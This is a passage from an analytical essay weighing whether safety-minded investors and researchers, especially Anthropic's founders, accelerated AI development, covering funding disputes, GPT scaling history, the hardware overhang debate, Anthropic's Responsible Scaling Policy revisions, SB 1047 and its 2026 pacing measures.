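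Tallinn also defended his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, he wrote, so without him Anthropic would have gone to venture capitalists from the start, perhaps at a better price. His giving grows with his wealth, and the world needs it more if AI advances quickly. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $1 billion initially to $380 billion in February 2026, so a stake bought at the initial valuation would have multiplied about 380 times, before allowing for shares issued since. If he had stayed out, other investors would have made that gain, and few of them would have spent it on safety.

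He granted part of the criticism. Under functional decision theory, you choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons as you do, so he said it was fair to ask what happens when every worried investor decides that one more investment makes no difference. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, had turned down an invitation to invest in the same round. Dai doubted that the theory applied to people, because their reasons differ too much. He declined because he did not want to signal approval of a new AI company, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

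Tallinn said the signal had made him hesitate too. He had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety organisation that now campaigns to halt the race to superintelligence. But he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined. He conceded that "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic with its first hires, and thought the founders had wanted to keep venture capital's profit motive out of their early strategy.

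Ellen accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere, which weakens the claim that safety money made Anthropic possible. But the early investors also provided their reputation for caring about safety, which a venture capitalist could not have done, and Tallinn's defence does much less to answer an objection to that. Ellen suggested that investors who fear a start-up will do harm should publish their concerns before they invest, so that recruits know what to watch for and executives can be held accountable.

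The plan to spend the returns on safety also depends on timing. Tallinn admitted that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money may arrive too late if AI becomes dangerous very soon. According to Ellen, grants through Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said that about half of his giving did not appear in those figures.

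### Does the money favour work the labs can live with?

Ellen thinks most safety funding has gone to work on the safety of AI that companies are building anyway, and too little has gone to people trying to restrict that AI. He says Open Philanthropy's network in particular kept working with the labs and national security officials on terms that helped the AI race continue. When a reader mentioned complaints that Open Philanthropy had discouraged public advocacy for fear of hurting Anthropic, Ellen asked for specific cases.

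Others had made similar accusations. In a LessWrong discussion of Open Philanthropy, Habryka said that grantees could by then criticise OpenAI freely, but that criticising Anthropic was slightly risky, especially if they said outright that Anthropic should stop. Another commenter said that Open Philanthropy trusted the labs too much and had therefore steered talent toward model testing and voluntary company policies. The commenter also said it had tried to hold back people who wanted to explain the risks bluntly to policymakers.

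Both also offered explanations other than protecting the labs. Habryka thought party politics caused the larger distortion. He said Moskovitz, who is active in the Democratic Party, did not want to fund policy work that looked even slightly right-wing. The other commenter expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the would-be advocates were too inexperienced, and guessed that its staff were less sure that the race would end badly. A funder who thinks alignment may be manageable will support research with the labs, which Ellen opposes because he thinks alignment is not manageable.

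The pattern of grants can't show which explanation is right, because a funder that honestly disagrees with Ellen would support much the same projects as one that is protecting its friends. Better evidence of protection would be a funder rejecting restrictive proposals that its own reviewers had rated highly, or grantees cutting criticism of Anthropic from drafts after talking to their funders. Tallinn is evidence against that explanation, since he had a large stake in Anthropic, yet by Ellen's own account his fund has been the main source of new money for groups that want to restrict unsafe AI development.

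### The AI Safety Camp dispute

Ellen himself was the subject of a funding dispute around the start of 2025. AI Safety Camp was trying to raise between $15,000 and $300,000 for its next edition, and the organisers warned that it might otherwise close. Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he would have considered filling the gap himself if not for Ellen, whose judgment he no longer trusted. He said he had heard several people hesitate over the camp for the same reason.

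Habryka called wanting to stop AI "pretty reasonable and good" and had himself accused Open Philanthropy of distorting the field. But he complained that Ellen made incomprehensible arguments with great confidence and reacted badly when people tried to explain what was wrong with them. Ellen replied that Habryka had given a judgment without pointing to anything specific, and that the forum sidelined people with unpopular ideas. Habryka answered that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen detailed feedback.

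The camp's defenders mostly pointed to its record. Linsefors said that each organiser could accept projects independently and that Ellen had accepted none she would have rejected. She added that other organisers came and went, and that the camp survived because Ellen stayed. A researcher who had attended an earlier edition thought Ellen's theory of control was wrong in a way that people associate with cranks. But he or she called that edition fantastic and would rather support the camp again than hope for a replacement.

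One former participant held back partly because of Ellen's campaigning, citing his "stop AI" activism and his opposition to AI art. An EA Forum writer who admired the camp claimed that Open Philanthropy could not fund it without committing "political suicide". An Open Philanthropy manager who had evaluated the camp replied that the leaders' involvement in protests had played no part in its rejection, and that protests alone would be unlikely to weigh much in such decisions. The writer linked to this correction and gave other obstacles: a low bar for project leaders, unnecessary stipends, and no way for donors to pay for technical research without also paying for advocacy. Ellen had resisted splitting the budget because he did not want organisers raising money for rival factions.

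A funder's account of its own motives is not conclusive. But the camp is a poor example of funders punishing opposition to the labs, because the camp's most prominent critic shared much of that opposition.

### Anthropic's money comes back

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its staff have ties to EA. In early 2026, a $6 billion offer to buy shares and an expected stock market listing were about to turn much of their shareholdings into money they could donate. One forum member had guessed that EA-aligned people held Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Habryka once estimated total AI safety spending at roughly $400 million a year. Even the low figure would cover more than twelve years of spending at that rate, although some of the money will go to global health and animal welfare.

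In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (May 2026), abrahamrowe described a growing unease that reminded him of the months before FTX collapsed. He was troubled by how money and closeness to power were changing people's choices, though he did not suspect fraud and thought Anthropic's work far more important than FTX's. He was leaving his job to start a charity, and kept getting the sense from the community that he should take a better-paid job or move to San Francisco instead. He wrote that many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. The post scored 414.

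In the replies, Nick Laing said that forum members gave too little weight to conflicts of interest. Ben West said he knew of few convincing cases of people corrupted by AI money. Most of the people he had met who trained new models had seemed comfortable with such work beforehand. Another commenter, calebp, answered that clever people who had been corrupted would still give thoughtful reasons that were hard to dismiss, so West was asking for evidence that would rarely exist even if corruption were common. That is a fair warning, but it also means that a thoughtful defence of Anthropic is not a sign of corruption, because an honest person would offer the same one.

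The worry about grantees is easier to investigate, because it does not require reading anyone's mind. Another forum writer argued in 2026 that organisations living on Anthropic money would lose the ability to conclude that Anthropic should be constrained, even if everybody involved were sincere, much as an institute that tests drugs has a problem if the manufacturer pays for it. The writer predicted that within five years, if the worry was right:

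- Shares in Anthropic would be the source of more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Organisations that had called for binding limits on the most advanced AI would grow more slowly than the field as a whole.

The writer would admit being wrong if most funding came from outside the industry and the funded organisations' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. The first prediction is a good measure of dependence. The second is weaker, because a campaigning group can grow slowly for many reasons, including poor work. Another forum member suggested a firewall between donors with a stake in Anthropic and the people who choose the grants. That would help most if grantees could see that it worked, since many may soften their criticism without being asked.

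Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote on X that EAs had been a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. He is usually sceptical of blaming people for worsening the race, since somebody else might have done the same, but he thought this excuse was weaker for EAs. He argued that EAs had played political games, whereas ordinary scientists in their place would have been more likely to state their fears plainly, and ordinary engineers would have expected a builder to show that a system was safe.

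Scott Alexander, a writer popular with both communities, replied that EA leaders had been open about the danger, citing Karnofsky's estimate of a 50% chance of disaster and Dario Amodei's of 25%. He added that MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders and helped to interest Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in AI. He thought that if safety-minded people had stayed away, the race would now be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, with hardly any serious alignment work. A third writer thought both men were confused about who believed what. This writer said Bensinger had treated Open Philanthropy's AI staff and Anthropic's leaders as one group, and considered Anthropic's leaders considerably less worried about AI escaping human control.

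Alexander conceded that dangerous AI would have arrived a couple of years later in his imagined world. He called those extra years pointless because people recognize the danger only as AI becomes more capable, so their response would have come later too. He is probably right that alarming products worry the public more than essays do. But laws, treaties and safety research also take time, so a two-year delay could matter a great deal for them.

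## Did safety-minded researchers speed up AI development?

Alexander's guess of a couple of years is for a world without safety-minded AI companies. In his September 2025 essay on Anthropic's founders, Ellen tries to show how safety-minded people sped up AI development. He follows eight people who worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, chiefly Dario Amodei, now its chief executive. He accuses them of scaling up OpenAI's GPT models, founding a rival that competed on capabilities, lobbying for weak rules, building ties with the military, and campaigning on risks that are cheap to address.

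Ellen calls the essay a countercase and says it is not balanced. He bases his conclusion on the first two charges. He thinks the actions described in each one shortened timelines so much that nothing else the group did could make up for it. He gives the group's safety research almost no weight, partly because he believes nobody can control AGI.

Ellen's title says that safety-minded researchers "acted as moderate accelerationists". A LessWrong commenter objected that he never defined the term, which could mean that they wanted faster AI, that they thought its benefits worth the risk, or only that they broke informal promises. Ellen then added a sentence saying that they "acted in effect" as accelerationists, by choosing actions that significantly sped up AI or locked it in. That makes the label a claim about results rather than motives, so whether it is true depends on what would have happened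 without them.

### From simulated backflips to ChatGPT

Ellen takes most of his history from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The history begins in 2017, when Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published a way to train AI on human preferences. People compare pairs of clips of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which clip they will prefer, and the system is trained to score well with that model. The researchers used this method to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try it on a system that could discuss human values, but OpenAI's first language model, GPT-1, was too weak. He began working with its creator, Alec Radford, and their teams built the much larger GPT-2.

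Amodei's teams also worked out "scaling laws", which predict how a model improves with more data, more computing power and more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Four future founders of Anthropic co-wrote the January 2020 paper that published these laws. Ellen thinks the paper showed competitors which direction to pursue.

Meanwhile, OpenAI needed money. Microsoft's executives favoured investing, but Bill Gates held out because he wanted an AI that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019, OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which won him over just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best chips available. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all the chips at once. OpenAI used them to build GPT-3 and began selling access to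 it in June 2020. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and the rest of the industry rushed to compete.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee did not say which claims were wrong, so the reply is a reason for caution but not a rebuttal. The published papers show who worked on what, but not whether Gates would have blocked the investment without the demonstration or whether Amodei's group was indispensable. Ellen himself notes that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling and that Radford, Sam Altman and others outside the safety community also pushed for it.

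### Would someone else have built it anyway?

The researchers' first justification was that another company would soon have done the same. Ellen replies that nobody else was prepared to. Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but that Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal. Ellen concludes that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years".

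The record of models that Google published looks less hesitant:

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |

T5 was seven times the size of GPT-2, and Google trained it on about 750 gigabytes of text from public web pages. This contradicts Ellen's statement that only Amodei and his collaborators were massively scaling such models on scraped text. Google also built a chatbot, Meena, before GPT-3 existed and chose not to release it. Nor did Google wait for ChatGPT to build giant models. PaLM, which Dean co-authored, was three times the size of GPT-3 and came out seven months before ChatGPT.

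Still, all the Google models in the table came after GPT-2, and PaLM came after GPT-3, so OpenAI may have prompted them. GPT-3 was also 16 times the size of T5, a jump that nobody else had attempted. Google most clearly lacked the willingness to release a chatbot, but its staff could leave and release one elsewhere. Two of the researchers behind its chatbots left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Ellen's guess requires that Google, Meta and start-ups like Character.AI would all have held off until about 2025, so an estimate of a one- or two-year delay is easier to defend.

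Ellen's guess is also about whether OpenAI existed at all, but he is accusing only one group of its employees. If Amodei's circle had refused to scale GPT-1, Radford and Sutskever would still have been there, with Altman raising money. But Ellen imagines the group going beyond refusal, by looking for allies and fighting the scaling, as Timnit Gebru did at Google, where she lost her job over a paper on the dangers of large language models. He accepts that the group would have had to leave OpenAI sooner, but thinks the safety community would now be in a better position to make choices. He may be right, though Gebru's protest didn't stop Google from scaling its models.

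### Scaling first to make it safe

Amodei's second justification was that OpenAI should build the largest model as fast as possible but delay its release, so that a careful team would have time to make it safe before reckless competitors caught up.

Ellen answers that OpenAI could not keep such a lead, because everyone else could learn what worked from its papers and demonstrations. Jack Clark, its policy director, delayed the release of GPT-2's code by about nine months, but outsiders could follow the published methods and train their own version. OpenAI then turned GPT-3 into a commercial product sooner than Amodei intended, and he apparently felt that Altman had misled him. Ellen also thinks the safety gains were shallow. He argues that companies would have trained their chatbots to behave acceptably anyway, because customers and regulators demand it.

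The best reply is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, work only on large models. A LessWrong commenter who debated Ellen could imagine training a language model to be both intelligent and safe, but not a recipe for safety that works without a particular kind of AI in mind.

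This reply justifies having a large model, but not publishing how to build one or selling access to it. The plan needed someone who could hold the model back, and Amodei didn't run OpenAI. Ellen's criticism is well supported here, since the plan failed in the way a sceptic would have predicted. The failure also helps explain why Amodei wanted his own company.

### The hardware overhang

The third justification is harder to assess. A "hardware overhang" is computing power that nobody is yet using for AI. If developers wait while chips improve, whoever finally scales up can do so suddenly, giving society little time to react. In hindsight, Christiano thought this effect was real and guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety work the community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier.

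The same LessWrong commenter granted that GPT-3 "clearly accelerated timelines with no direct safety benefit", but thought it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to come out sooner. The commenter would rather have dangerous AI come sooner and develop slowly, because researchers would then have longer to work with its weaker predecessors. Someone who expects safety to come from theory would prefer that dangerous AI come later.

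Ellen's main answer is that using chips creates demand for more of them. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, Nvidia expanded production, and Altman later asked the United Arab Emirates to invest in new chip factories, which seems to conflict with the aim of reducing an overhang. The commenter agreed that the boom had increased the supply of AI chips but maintained that earlier language models still mean a slower takeoff. Ellen admitted that he did not know how to model this.

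Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary progress would make four times as much computing power available for AI over several years, and that an AI boom would multiply this by another ten. If developers waited, they could make a sudden fourfold leap, but would then need new factories to grow further. If they scaled early, they would avoid that leap, but when AI became able to do AI research, they would have 40 times as much computing power as at the start. That could make the most dangerous stage faster. The commenter's argument looks stronger if the boom has a weaker effect on supply. Early scaling also gave researchers and governments years of experience with real systems, so the supply of computing power does not settle the question alone.

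### Founding a competitor

Hao reports that the scaling laws made Amodei's group hurry to leave OpenAI, because the cost of competing was rising. One member told her, "we're on a clock". In 2022 one of the Amodeis said that Anthropic should not race ahead or build much bigger models than others. At first Anthropic showed real restraint. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but released it only after ChatGPT came out.

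Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic would not push the frontier of capabilities. Others got the same impression. Employees later said that this had been a strategy at the time, never an explicit commitment. By then, Anthropic was raising money for a far more capable model. It released a chatbot that could read about 75,000 words at once, Claude 3 Opus, which programmers came to prefer, and, in October 2024, an agent that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance beyond the state of the art and that Anthropic released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but he still considers Anthropic reckless.

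In 2023, a forum commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened AI timelines by three to five months, mainly by making OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. The writer he was debating replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by as many months, because research continues in the meantime. That writer had worried more about such acceleration in mid-2022 and thought it would do much less further damage once ChatGPT was out. The reply is persuasive for ordinary products but less so for ChatGPT, which drew in money and talent that might otherwise have come later.

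Amodei now accepts part of the charge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that leading the industry gives Anthropic more power to pull others towards good practices, which he calls the "race to the top", "but being ahead also accelerates the field". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He thinks the company's record vindicates the strategy overall. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to build more capable AI, which is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Ellen and Amodei therefore agree that Anthropic's success speeds up AI, but disagree about whether the company's other effects make up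 for that.

### Weak rules

Ellen's third charge is that Anthropic preferred rules it could write and change itself. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models. The first version required the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Ellen warned that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, and said he did not trust its board to object. The trust meant to protect Anthropic's mission had helped fill the board with people known for growing technology companies, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix.

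In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the central promise. It now lists separately what it plans to do whatever its competitors do and what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace, and adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". This reasoning is close to the argument from inevitability that its founders had used at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

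The revision supports Ellen's critique more clearly than any other event, but the policy did have some influence. When announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that the idea had informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Christiano had argued in 2023 that voluntary policies would make regulation more likely, and Ellen that they would distract from it. Events have supported Christiano's prediction more than Ellen's, though the laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and contain much less about when companies must stop.

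Ellen's other example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophes. Anthropic's letter to the legislature confirms his main point. The company objected that the state could sue "even if no actual harm has occurred" and wanted the bill to focus on liability after a disaster. It also opposed creating a state agency to set standards. By another critic's count, legislators fully granted five of Anthropic's nine requests and partly granted three. The company then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill.

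By November 2026 Amodei had moved a long way from that position. He proposed mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside companies, and government power to block both the release and the internal training of dangerous models. In 2024 Anthropic had resisted enforcement of this kind, which blocks a model before it does harm. Amodei also wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, whereas in 2025 he had wanted state laws to focus narrowly on transparency. The new proposals count against Ellen's picture of a company that always seeks minimal rules. But they commit Anthropic to little until there is a bill to support, and Anthropic weakened SB 1047 while legislators were working on the details.

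### The military and the cheap risks

In November 2024 Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies, and in 2025 it won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Ellen feared that the company would gradually help to automate killing, and that secrecy would keep it from knowing how the agencies used its models. His fifth, related charge was that Anthropic warned about risks it could easily address, such as chatbots that help to make bioweapons, but kept quiet about surveillance and authoritarianism in the United States because speaking up would threaten its business.

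The dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is strong evidence against that explanation, because Anthropic took a public stand on the issues Ellen said it would avoid. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which also endangered its business with defence contractors. Anthropic went to court rather than give in.

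The dispute also confirmed how closely Anthropic had come to work with the military. Amodei said the Pentagon was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and he objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because today's AI is too unreliable for them. Ellen opposed building any system used to kill people, a limit Anthropic never accepted.

Some of Anthropic's other choices do fit the pattern of cheap fixes. The company said it had put its bioweapon safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and it loosened the RSP before reaching levels that might require safeguards one company couldn't provide. In September 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, but only after they sued.

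### Slowing down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Ellen had been saying for years that safety work could not keep up at the current pace. But Amodei still rejects a pause and says he believes safe AI is possible.

Two months later he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

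*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the figure does not measure how much the company as a whole speeds up AI. It does show that a delay can disadvantage a company and still give the world very little extra time.

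Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrected the 50 to 85. Gould and Bostock (2026) were slightly more optimistic in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Using the AI Futures Project's model, they found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is so short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

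These steps are evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up speed for safety, but the steps are small, which supports Ellen's view that voluntary restraint cannot replace regulation. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.
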